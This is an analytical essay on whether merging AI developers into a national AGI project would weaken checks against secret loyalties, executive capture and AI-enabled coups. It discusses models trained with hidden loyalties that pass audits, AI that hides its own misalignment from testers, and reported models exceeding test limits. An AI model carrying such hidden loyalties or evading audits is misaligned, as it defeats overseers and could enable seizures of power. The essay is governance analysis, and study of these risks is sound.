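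An auditor looking for a secret loyalty in an AI model can test its behavior in many situations, study its internal activity and search its training data. This requires AI tools roughly as good as the developer's, as well as access to the model. If a single project had a large lead, no outsider would have such tools. The project's audits of itself would be unreliable because the AI systems doing them might share the loyalty.

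Suppose, using invented numbers, that two independent outside auditors examine a secretly loyal model and each has a 40% chance of finding the loyalty. The chance that both miss it is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so the chance that at least one finds it is 64%. If a merger absorbs the only outsiders with the skill to look, this outside check is lost. The project's own staff might still find the loyalty, but they would work for the people who had put it there.

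The 36% depends on the auditors' errors being independent. Suppose half of all secret loyalties are of a kind that neither auditor can detect, and each auditor independently finds the other kind 80% of the time. Each still has a 40% chance of finding a given loyalty, but both would miss it in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 52% of cases. Adding more auditors with the same blind spot would barely help, since even ten would miss about 50% of secret loyalties, compared with 0.6% for ten whose errors were independent.

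AI companies seem likely to share blind spots because they hire from the same small pool of researchers and learn from the same published methods. A developer can also withhold its training data from every auditor and train a model to pass any test it knows about. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that a team with access to its own company's testing code could teach a model to pass. A rival's unpublished tests would therefore be more valuable.

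The example leaves out deterrence, which favors having several developers. A company planning to give its model a secret loyalty can't know what tests others will run or later invent. Davidson imagines someone discovering the loyalty five years later in a stored copy of the model. So even auditors who usually miss secret loyalties might discourage an executive from trying.

### Dependence on one supplier

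If several companies developed AI, the government and armed forces could use one company's AI to watch another's. Davidson's example is a military robot that OpenAI's system controls and Anthropic's system can shut down. If the two companies trained their systems separately, a secret loyalty in one system would not make one in the other much more likely. He thinks two developers would provide much of this benefit. If one project supplied all the AI, a single secret loyalty or security flaw could affect every system in use, including weapons.

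Five weapons manufacturers that all build on one project's AI would depend on a single AI supplier, so the number of contractors can overstate how widely power is spread. Davidson and colleagues make this point when they recommend that military AI come from several independent projects.

A second supplier of military AI might not be enough to prevent a coup. Coup leaders usually succeed by persuading everyone with weapons that they have already won, so a determined minority can win if the majority stands aside. Davidson suggests in the interview that secret control of 10% of military AI systems could suffice if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. The second company's systems would need both the ability and the instructions to stop the first company's.

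### Exclusive access to the best systems

Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. Davidson and his co-authors worry about this because such systems could help someone seizing power with hacking, weapons design and political strategy. If many organizations had similar systems, they could keep one another in check.

Some delay between building a model and selling it is normal. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and had still not released it the following April. Both companies had a reason to hurry because they faced competition. A single project would have no such reason, and it could cite safety or national security as grounds for waiting longer. Sometimes that would be justified, for example if the model could design weapons.

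Access to the newest models can also narrow inside a developer. Employees now have access because they need the models for their research. If AI took over that research, the leaders might be the only people with access, and they could demand versions without safety restrictions. This could happen at a private company as easily as in a national project. But three chief executives with private access to similar systems could still obstruct one another, while the head of a single project would have no rival with a comparable system.

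*AI-Enabled Coups* uses a fictional "Project Prometheus" to illustrate how the dangers might combine. The US government creates the project in 2030 by merging AI development under one director. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He then has them build secret loyalties into every later model because he fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology. Outside organizations test the models rigorously but fail to detect the loyalties, because the project is too far ahead of them. When the President tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director uses the army's robots to take power. The story shows why the loss of capable outsiders matters even when testing is compulsory, but it is not evidence that any of this is likely.

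### How concentrated AI development would be anyway

The harm from a merger depends on how much competition there was before it. When Davidson and his co-authors wrote in April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge. The same three companies still make the strongest public models in December 2026. A merger would therefore reduce the number of leading developers from about three to one, a smaller change than "ending competition" suggests.

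Davidson doesn't think the present arrangement is safe. He says in the interview that the heads of AI companies face few effective checks, and he puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he calls "very made up". He thinks a central project carefully designed to prevent coups could be safer than the status quo, though several well-regulated projects would probably be safer still. Someone could accept all his reasoning and still prefer a well-designed central project if they thought Congress was more likely to create one than to regulate several projects well.

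The number of leading developers might also fall without any government action. Training the best models is very expensive, while serving one more customer is cheap, and such industries tend toward monopoly. Hadshar and Davidson reply in Forethought's note that high costs tend to reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of building it, two developers can split the revenue evenly and both make money. For example, if AGI costs $100 billion to build and total revenue is $250 billion, each would spend $100 billion and receive $125 billion.

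This reply assumes that a second seller doesn't reduce the total that customers pay. If competition pushed that total down to $180 billion, each developer would receive $90 billion and lose money. The low prices that spread access widely also make it harder for a second developer to survive. The authors have other reasons to expect more than one developer, including antitrust law and the innovation that competition encourages. The record so far supports them. In the coup report, they cite a dataset of the most expensive models that includes four groups from 2000 to 2020 and more than twenty since.

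A sudden lead is harder to rule out. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will produce as much progress as three years at recent rates, roughly the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. If that happened, a company four months behind could no longer audit the leader's systems with comparable tools. Rivals would then provide the least protection when secret loyalties were easiest to build. This is one researcher's forecast, but if he is right, companies would need to stay close in capability, as well as stay in business, to protect against secret loyalties.

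### Whether rivals check one another in practice

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. According to VentureBeat, both companies found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resisted attempts to get around their safety rules, while general chat models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 were open to misuse. Each company thus helped publish unflattering results about a rival. But misuse of a public model is much easier to detect than a loyalty its developer has hidden.

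The companies later came close to a further agreement, to test each other's AI, The Information reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. They got as far as contracts before abandoning it for unknown reasons, according to Ehsan (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, a second-hand account on an investment site. Ehsan suggests several obstacles. A tester learns where a competitor's model is weak, and can use its answers to train a cheaper imitation. A company that releases a model after a rival's written warning also creates evidence for anyone who later sues it. Elon Musk, whose own company develops AI, had proposed in July 2026 that rival developers review one another's models before release (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). He has also said that the liability for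 ignoring a rival's warning would be enormous.

Some of the most useful scrutiny of AI developers has come from organizations that don't compete with them. OpenAI disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, contacted it on August 3, 2026 about a cybersecurity exercise in which models from OpenAI and another developer had gone beyond the limits of the test. The institute identified 19 such events, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A merger of American companies would not abolish the British institute, so some capable outsiders could remain.

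But they would need the project's consent, and developers already sometimes withhold theirs. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic declined to give the institute its latest model. Later that September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that the institute would not get new models from either company. The institute did publish tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on December 1, so OpenAI did not shut it out for long.

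Auditors may also be unable to publish what they find. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, because they fear losing trade secrets. If each of two independent auditors finds a secret loyalty 40% of the time, but only half of their findings reach anyone who can act, each exposes it 20% of the time. The loyalty then stays hidden 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, up from 36% if every finding did reach someone who can act.

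The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore gives only modest support to the claim that rival developers police one another. They are able to test one another, but they do so only occasionally and by agreement. This weakens the argument that a merger would remove a working safeguard. The narrower argument that a merger would make such testing harder to require seems sound, because a government can require it while several developers exist, but after a merger would first have to rebuild the expertise outside the project.

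### Open-weight models as a check

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The best ones trail the leading companies' models by some months, and many come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, which a merger of American companies would not absorb. Open-weight models could limit how much a single project could charge and how far everyone else fell behind.

Two trends that Davidson and colleagues cite explain why smaller developers can afford to match the most advanced models of a year or two ago but not the current ones. The cost of training the most advanced models grows about 2.5-fold each year, while the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of three. If computing power accounts for nearly all the cost, a model that costs $900 million to train today could be matched for about $300 million next year and $100 million the year after. By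 then, the most advanced model would cost about $5.6 billion to train.

The faster AI progresses, the less useful an open-weight model six months behind the frontier becomes. At recent rates, such a model is still useful to auditors and a decent substitute for most customers. If three years of progress took four months, as in Davidson's scenario, and that pace lasted, a six-month lag would equal four and a half years of progress at today's rate. Open-weight models would then be of little use for auditing the project's newest systems.

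Open-weight models are a poor second supplier for the armed forces. The Pentagon could hardly use a Chinese model to guard against secret loyalties in an American one, since a foreign government might have inserted its own loyalty into the Chinese model. A central project could also ask the government to restrict open-weight models on national security grounds. Officials would struggle to judge whether the request was justified if most of the people qualified to advise them worked for the project.

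## What a national project would do to checks on the President

Executive capture means that the President's circle controls an AGI project and that Congress, the courts and the public cannot effectively check it. The project's leaders could also gain power over the government if officials came to depend on AI systems that only the project could build or understand. Davidson and colleagues take both possibilities seriously, naming heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, in which AI replaces human supporters.

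A safeguard against one of these dangers can make the other worse. If Congress protected the project's director from dismissal, a President would find it harder to use the project for personal ends, but nobody could quickly remove a director who was plotting. A President who could fire the director at will could stop such a plot but could also install a crony. Aschenbrenner mostly fears ambitious executives, which helps explain why he sees putting the government in charge as a solution.

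### Governing without human cooperation

Hadshar and Davidson expect AGI developers to work closely with the government however many developers there are. But they argue in Forethought's note that fewer projects would mean closer integration, because officials have limited time and there is only one President. A national project would gain government resources unrelated to AI, and it and the government would become less independent of each other.

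The project's legal relationship to the government probably matters more than the President's time. A private company can sue the government, lobby Congress or turn down a contract, so a President who wants its help usually has to bargain, whereas a federal agency takes orders. Aschenbrenner's joint venture would fall somewhere between the two, depending on its contracts.

Close ties to an AI developer would not by themselves let a President escape the law, because even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse, stall or talk to the press. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could end this dependence by replacing human staff with systems "singularly loyal" to one person. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts and can operate robots as well as any soldier. They estimate that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions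 of copies of a human-level system, day and night. They also cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. At such prices, even a President who did not intend to seize power would have good reason to automate the government.

They don't expect military and government AI to be slavishly obedient by default, since the public and the press would want it to follow the law. Their scenarios show how that protection might fail. In one, a popular president announces that AI will take over work throughout the executive branch, putting presidential directives first with only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but the president replaces staff with loyal AI anyway, and the courts give way under pressure. In another, military officials rush to buy robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The developers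 train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders, even if nobody intended a coup when the robots went into service.

Human staff can stop an unlawful plan by refusing to take part or by exposing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plan needs twenty officials and each independently has a 10% chance of doing so. The chance that all twenty go along is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If copies of an AI model that never refuses replace eighteen of them, only two people can still object, and the chance rises to 81%. If the model instead has a 90% chance of refusing, and all its copies make the same choice, the chance is about 8%, slightly lower than with an all-human staff. Whoever trains the model therefore makes in advance a decision that eighteen people used to make separately.

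Both low figures understate the risk. Officials watch one another, and many will comply once their colleagues have, so the chance that all twenty cooperate is higher than 12%. Someone refused by an AI model can reword the order and try again. If the model judged each version independently and refused 90% of the time, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 65% of the time, and the plan's overall chance of success would rise from 8% to about 53%. A human official would remember the earlier attempts and could testify about them, whereas an operator can restart a model with no memory of them.

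Congress and the courts would keep their formal powers, but they rely on other people to exercise most of them. The marshals who enforce federal court orders belong to the Justice Department, and congressional investigators need witnesses and documents from inside the agencies. In October 1973, the attorney general and his deputy left office rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. A third official dismissed the prosecutor, but the episode helped turn Congress against Nixon. An AI workforce that carried out such an order at once would give Congress no comparable warning.

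Congress could also cut off the project's funding, but this would have less effect if the project could support itself by selling AI services. Hadshar and Davidson consider restricting the project's right to make money as one check, but they doubt that such rules would last and ask what would stop the project from ignoring its checks once it had become very powerful. The public would have less leverage too. A general strike works because the country needs the strikers, and Davidson and colleagues point out that a government with enough AI workers could withstand one.

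### From defeating foreign armies to ruling at home

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, arrive at a similar worry by starting from their opponents' main assumption, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage over all others. They say superintelligence would then have to undermine the threat of nuclear retaliation and bring a sudden leap in military capability, because rivals could keep pace with gradual gains.

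Katzke and Futerman infer that the few people who control the system would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the United States as well as over foreign rivals. These people might run a company, lead the government's project or belong to some part of the national security establishment. A coup would be far more likely to succeed, and democracy would survive only through their goodwill and competence. A race would also force the developers to work quickly and without public input, leaving little time to devise better restraints. So a successful American project would endanger the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect from China.

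Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who wants to race because they believe superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage should also fear how that advantage could be used at home. They don't claim that the belief is true, but someone who gives it up to avoid their conclusion also loses the reason for racing. The argument works against Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of months could decide a war. It has less force against people who want a national project to stop the theft of model weights or to restrain reckless companies, because neither aim depends on a decisive military advantage.

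The shared assumption is open to doubt. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a fear that superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or build a perfect missile defense. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and others who expect spies to erase any lead. If AI becomes "intelligence on tap" spread across thousands of businesses, as *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* describes, Congress and the states might have much the same help from AI as the President.

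Even if the assumption is true, the inference from power over foreign armies to power at home needs more support than Katzke and Futerman give it. A missile submarine can destroy an enemy's cities but can't arrest a senator or collect taxes. If the project's military advantage consisted of better missile defenses and submarine detectors, it would add little to the President's power over Americans. The inference holds only if the AI can also police, persuade, spy and administer, as a superintelligence presumably could.

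The US government already has overwhelming force against its own citizens, and Aschenbrenner notes that the military could seize power now if it wanted to. More firepower would therefore make little difference to the risk of a coup, but a loyal AI workforce would greatly increase it by reducing the number of people who have to support one. Davidson and colleagues describe this mechanism, and adding it makes Katzke and Futerman's conclusion much more convincing.

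Executive capture wouldn't require superintelligence or a military lead over China, so someone who considers a decisive military advantage far-fetched can still have good reason to fear it. Congress and the state governments have no nuclear deterrent, and a President begins with legal command of the armed forces, so robot soldiers as good as human ones might be enough. But the project's staff, data centers and power supply would be within reach of American judges, police and disgruntled employees. This protection would matter a great deal at the beginning and less as AI took over the guarding and maintenance.

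### An order of doubtful legality

Suppose that, a few weeks before an election, the President orders the Treasury to freeze the bank accounts of twelve groups that organize protests. An emergency law lets the President block property in which foreigners have an interest, and the White House says a hostile government is paying the groups. The evidence is classified and thin, and competent lawyers could argue for or against the order's legality.

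In an agency staffed by people, Treasury lawyers would ask for the evidence and a written legal opinion. Somebody might leak the order, and a senior official might resign. The agency might well obey, since officials usually presume that a President's orders are lawful. But obeying would take days or weeks and leave memos and witnesses. The groups would have a fair chance of getting before a judge in time for the ruling to matter.

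An AI workforce trained to obey its chain of command would freeze the accounts within minutes, and the groups would find out when their payments failed. They could still sue, and a judge could order the Treasury to release the money, but the workforce would act on that order only if its superiors passed it on. Even a President unwilling to defy a court openly could issue a new freeze on slightly different grounds each time a judge struck one down. This would exhaust an office full of human lawyers but take an AI workforce almost no effort, and the President would need to keep it up only until the election.

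An AI workforce trained to follow the law would presumably refuse to jail the opposition's candidate without charge. The freeze is a harder case because the law is unclear, and the workforce would need a rule for such cases. It might accept the Justice Department's opinion, as human agencies generally do. But the President appoints the department's leaders, so following this rule could amount to obeying the President.

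The AI might instead rely on its own reading of the statute. The people who trained it would then have decided what a disputed law means for every agency at once, and if they were wrong, the AI could block an elected President's lawful order. Or it might wait for a court to rule. But judges decide only the cases that people bring, and a final ruling can take months. That delay would be dangerous if the President were responding to a real attack.

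Katzke and Futerman say that a superintelligence would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, just as we might want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. A soldier's duty to refuse would help in flagrant cases, but American military law presumes that an order is lawful unless it is plainly illegal, so an AI workforce with the same duties would still freeze the accounts.

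An AI that obeys the law could still help a would-be dictator, because legislators have not had time to prohibit most of what AI makes newly possible. In another of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, an AI developer replaces its senior engineers with a system trained to follow any legal instruction, after managers argue that further ethical limits would harm productivity. If told to, the system will insert secret loyalties into the next generation of models unless the law forbids it.

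When a law's meaning is unclear, many officials now make provisional judgments, some of them bad, and the courts decide later. The courts can do this because officials act slowly and tell others what they have been ordered to do. A law-following AI might therefore be a fairly good safeguard without being a brilliant judge, if it delayed actions it couldn't undo, reported doubtful orders to someone outside the executive branch, and obeyed the courts over the President. Whether it did these things would depend on who trained it, and in a national project that person would probably answer to the President. If a private company trained it, the company would have some say over which presidential orders the government carried out, which many people who distrust the President would not want either.

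### A President or a chief executive

Aschenbrenner's reply is strongest on this point. He argues in *Situational Awareness* that someone will command superintelligence whatever the government does, and that without a government project it will be the head of a company. He thinks such a person could plausibly overthrow the US government without help from employees, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. A chief executive answers to a board, and sometimes chooses its members, while elections, courts, impeachment and a two-term limit constrain a President.

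He calls his position Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman who trusted institutions that had lasted over new ones designed from theory. He considers relying on benevolent chief executives the radical proposal. American checks and balances have survived for hundreds of years, he says, while the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He presumably means OpenAI's nonprofit board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. He also points out that the country doesn't keep the government's nuclear weapons in check by letting private companies have their own. In his view, government control of the most powerful weapons was a great achievement of civilization because it replaced a fight of all against all with courts and laws.

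Anthropic's plan for governing itself as a public company supports part of this. Its *Form S-1* (2026), filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that a single Class F share would carry 50.1% of the vote on almost all shareholder decisions. A company owned by the seven co-founders would hold that share, and new stock could not dilute it. Public shareholders would divide the other 49.9%, and Anthropic warns them that they generally won't be able to affect the outcome of any vote. If most of the founders couldn't agree, the Class F share would follow the public vote. It would disappear once the holding company had included fewer than three founders for 90 days.

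Another single share, Class T, belongs to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and lets the trustees elect a majority of the board. Four of the five trustee seats are filled, one of them by Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous LessWrong post from shortly before the filing, loops (2026) writes that the trustees choose their own successors and that the agreement governing the trust was not public at the time. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, writes that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left.

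The trust and the founders' company would together choose every director, so eleven unelected people would decide who supervises one of the leading AI developers. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported before the filing that the founders sought their extra votes partly to protect themselves from outside shareholders. Those votes could protect spending on safety from investors who want quicker profits, but they also remove an outside check and leave power divided between two small groups inside the company's own structure.

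In August, Schneier and Sanders (2026) made a case for public ownership unrelated to weapons. They argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that if the two companies fail in the financial markets, the government should take them over and run them as a public service. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, and Nathan Sanders doubt that AI companies can stay profitable when new models lose their value within months and competitors give similar ones away. They would separate research from computing, moving research to something like the national laboratories, under closer supervision by Congress. The data centers would become strictly regulated public utilities with local or regional owners.

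Schneier and Sanders propose nationalization without a national AGI project, because they want public AI to be useful and open and dismiss the pursuit of AGI as fanciful and antisocial. Separating research from computing, as they suggest, would be a real obstacle to executive capture, since a President who controlled the laboratories would still need many regional data centers to cooperate. But they also call for turning the companies into US government agencies, which normally belong to the executive branch. Although Congress can investigate an agency and cut its budget, the President usually picks its head. They say little about a President who wants the agency's models to serve the White House. That omission is serious unless AI remains a useful but ordinary product, as they expect.

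The critics' best answer to Aschenbrenner draws on one of his own examples of a check that has lasted, generals who refuse to follow illegal orders. The hundreds of years of experience he relies on come from a government with a human staff, so they are weak evidence if AI takes over the work of generals and the people below them. His remark that the military could already seize power has the same weakness, because a seizure would take the cooperation of a great many soldiers, and their reluctance has done much to protect the country. Nuclear weapons are a poor test of these checks because they never offered a President a way to replace the civil service.

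Advocates of a national project recognize the danger. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) concedes that superintelligence would concentrate power in unprecedented ways, and calls for mechanisms "analogous to the nuclear chain of command" so that no person or group can use it unchecked. But the President has sole authority to order a nuclear launch, and the chain of command was built to stop everyone else from launching a weapon. That makes it a bad model for restraining the President, though it would be a reasonable one for restraining a rogue director or company head.

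On September 14, 2026, after Dario Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had called for stronger oversight, Donald Trump posted that the only control AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country has one. The New York Times covered the post that day, as did Scribner (2026) in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. Scribner also quotes his claim that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he credits his administration with having stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things.

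Trump was arguing against new regulation, not proposing a national project, so the post isn't evidence of a plan to capture one. But it is relevant to Aschenbrenner's claim that the country will need the government to take charge "regardless of the Administration", because the checks on a national project would have to work under a President who thinks his own judgment is the only one required.

His point about existing power over the companies is also largely right, and it weakens the comparison between a President and a chief executive. The head of an AI company is subject to the government's power. The Pentagon, for instance, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute with the company. A company head could escape this control only by becoming stronger than the state. Aschenbrenner thinks this is possible, and it would be a disaster. A President who controlled a national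 project would already have the state's powers and would need to escape only Congress and the courts.

Still, much of this danger comes from automating the government and would exist without a merger. If five companies sold AI soldiers, a President who wanted obedient ones would need just one willing seller, and a company that insisted on lawful behavior might lose the contract to a less scrupulous rival. Competition could even speed up the change. The number of developers matters more outside the executive branch. With several of them, Congress, the courts, state governments and newspapers could buy capable AI from companies that don't answer to the President, and use it to investigate the government, prepare lawsuits and defend their own networks. After a merger, they would have to get their best AI from a project run by the branch they were trying to check.

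## How secrecy narrows oversight

Congress, the courts and the press can investigate an AGI project only if they know roughly what it is doing. Classification keeps that information from them, and anyone who leaks it risks prosecution. Inside the project, compartments limit each employee to the information his or her job requires. One team might discover that a model sometimes deceives its testers while another team prepares to let the same model run the project's computer network. Anyone who knew both facts would object, but in a strictly compartmented project perhaps only the director and a few deputies would know both.

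### Kokotajlo's case against training AGI in secret

In an April 2025 post for AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that AI companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it. He expected project leaders to keep AGI secret for longer, even while using it to automate their research, because they would fear a public backlash, competitors racing harder, and enemies at home or abroad getting the work stopped. If AI sped up research as much as he expected, a delay of even a few months would also hide far more progress than it does now.

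He thought such a secret would be easier to keep than earlier ones in the industry. His examples were Dragonfly, Google's plan for a censored search engine in China, and Maven, its work on drone footage for the Pentagon. Google gave up both after employees protested. An AGI project could do much of its research with AI, so fewer people could leak or protest.

By default, Kokotajlo wrote, only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff would know what the newest systems could do. A few dozen people would have to make those systems trustworthy and judge whether they had succeeded. A similarly small group of company leaders and selected executive branch officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to believe and which precautions were worth taking. One of his examples is whether to spend time and money retraining a system so that people could follow its reasoning. Another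 is whether an AI should side with the company or the government if the two came into conflict. Outside scientists could help a great deal with the first decision. The second is political, and technical skill gives the people inside the project no special claim to make it.

Kokotajlo included the White House in this small group because he thinks that even leaders who wanted power for themselves would bring in the President. Otherwise, a single whistleblower could alarm the White House into shutting the project down. If the leaders had already told the President that the technology was dangerous and that China must not get it, the President's first thought about a whistleblower would be "Traitor!" The White House could then help prevent leaks and discredit anyone who leaked anyway. The President would lack the expertise to judge whether the project was safe, and would hesitate to consult many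 experts because they might leak too.

Kokotajlo's argument is about incentives. He offers no evidence that anyone is planning such a thing, but the argument doesn't depend on bad intentions. A director who sincerely feared Chinese spies would give the President the same briefing as one plotting a coup, and the President couldn't easily tell them apart. Kokotajlo goes too far when he suggests that probably no other part of the government could stop the project without the President's approval. Congress could refuse to fund it, although it would need to know what it was funding to do so.

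He thought secrecy raised two risks, the first being that nobody would notice a misaligned system. He believed people could find and fix most alignment failures, but that in a few, the system itself would try to keep people from noticing. Once AI was broadly more capable than its makers and had wide permissions, one such failure could be catastrophic, and he expected hurried, automated research to produce several. A small group working in secret would be less likely to catch them, partly because its members would want to believe that the methods they had approved were sound. He thought the most likely outcome was a misaligned superhuman system that the people in charge believed was aligned.

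The other risk arises if the superhuman AI does what it is told. The tiny group controlling it could then use it to take over the government while almost nobody outside the group knew that it existed. Better alignment research reduces the risk of misalignment but makes this second risk more pressing, because an obedient system is more useful to a would-be dictator. Disclosure is unusual in that it should reduce both risks.

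A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the AI Futures Project post doubted that publicity would do much to prevent a concentration of power. The commenter argued that power will belong to whoever chooses a superintelligence's goals, which by default means the developers, or the President if they tell the President. In the commenter's view, if the developers went public and tried to organize a democratic decision, either the government would take control of the process or the result would be close to random, because nobody knows how to combine so many people's wishes faithfully. The commenter is right that publicity gives nobody a veto, and Kokotajlo concedes that the same few people would still make the decisions. He claims only that a takeover is less likely if the rest of society can see it coming. That seems reasonable if development takes months, during which employees can resign and legislators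 can act, but much less so if everything is settled in a week.

### What Congress knew about the bomb

Kokotajlo's precedent is the Manhattan Project, which he says stayed hidden from Congress partly because its leaders feared losing their funding.

The Manhattan Project at first spent money that Congress had appropriated for other purposes, such as the Army Corps of Engineers, but by 1944 it needed more. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, describes how officials asked congressional leaders to hide $800 million in a military spending bill and to discourage questions about it. The money went under the heading "expediting production". Congress approved it, but only seven or eight members knew it was for the bomb. One senator got a phone call an hour before the secret briefing and was told not to tell even his staff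 where he was going. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found no real discussion of the bill's contents.

Many members of Congress could still tell that something large was going on. In February 1945, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson noted their "growing restlessness and impatience" in his *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*. About 120,000 people were working at the Manhattan Project's sites, and constituents were passing on rumors of waste. Two weeks before the memo, Patterson had told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had cost $1.2 billion and was vital to winning the war. He declined to answer several further questions, and the subcommittee did not object.

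Two members of Congress were more persistent. Senator Harry Truman's committee investigating war spending decided to visit the project's plant near Pasco, Washington. The War Department refused, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded Truman to drop the matter, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Representative Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the subcommittee that handled the Army's budget, threatened to demand an investigation. At a meeting with Engel and two colleagues, Patterson said that he himself did not know the nature of the project. He then recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him "for the time being". Engel eventually got to see the Tennessee site.

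Truman and Engel were looking for waste, which is among the most routine work legislators do. Secrecy obstructed even that, and it left nearly all of Congress unable to ask whether the country should build such a weapon or how it should use one. The memo gives less support to Kokotajlo's claim about motive. Patterson describes a "constant problem" of getting money while protecting the secret, but doesn't mention any fear that Congress would cut the project off. Saying that the project was secret from Congress is also too strong, because congressional leaders knew about it and agreed to help. That may be more troubling for anyone worried about a future AGI project, since a President might need only the cooperation of a few senior members and wouldn't have to deceive the whole legislature.

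The Soviet Union learned much more. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official account by the National Counterintelligence Center, describes Soviet espionage at the project's laboratories in Berkeley, Chicago and Los Alamos. The thefts from Los Alamos in late 1944 and early 1945 were the most valuable. The physicist Klaus Fuchs acquired much of the technical knowledge he passed to the Soviets there, and an Army sergeant, David Greenglass, helped steal more. The project's security officers did not discover any of the Los Alamos spying until after the war. They found no German or Japanese espionage, so the secrecy may well have worked against the wartime enemies, even though it failed against the Soviet Union, which later became a rival.

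The sources in that account worked in the laboratories, so keeping Congress uninformed did nothing to stop them. But telling more members of Congress would presumably have led to more leaks. Speaker Sam Rayburn recalled that he once caught one of the few members who knew about the project talking to a reporter, and persuaded the reporter not to publish. The project already had trouble with its own workers. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports that security officers handled more than 1,500 cases of information reaching unauthorized people, most of them apparently careless talk, and about 100 cases of suspected espionage.

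Compartmentalization also hindered the Manhattan Project's own work. General Groves's staff organized employees into small teams and forbade them to discuss one another's work. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that without these rules, scientists would have realized eighteen months earlier that the project could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs. "We did not put two and two together", he said, because each two was in a different compartment. Szilard was one of the policy's fiercest critics and nobody can check his figure, but other scientists complained too, and Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month largely because of the security rules. In an AGI project, similar rules might keep anyone from connecting separate signs that a model was deceiving its makers.

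### The encryption flaws of 2026

Some discoveries are dangerous to publish. On December 5, 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had first told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

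They have a strong reason to withhold the methods. An attacker could use a published method at once, whereas defenders have to replace the vulnerable encryption everywhere it is used. Newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. But even Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving their own systems to these standards until the first half of 2027. In a public warning three days before the joint statement, the National Security Agency pointed out that some devices are difficult or impossible to update, so their owners may have to buy new hardware (NSA, 2026).

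Anthropic had made the opposite choice in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing them helped cryptographers and was of very little use to attackers. The company seems to have decided each case by how much harm publication would do, which is a much better rule than keeping everything secret or publishing everything.

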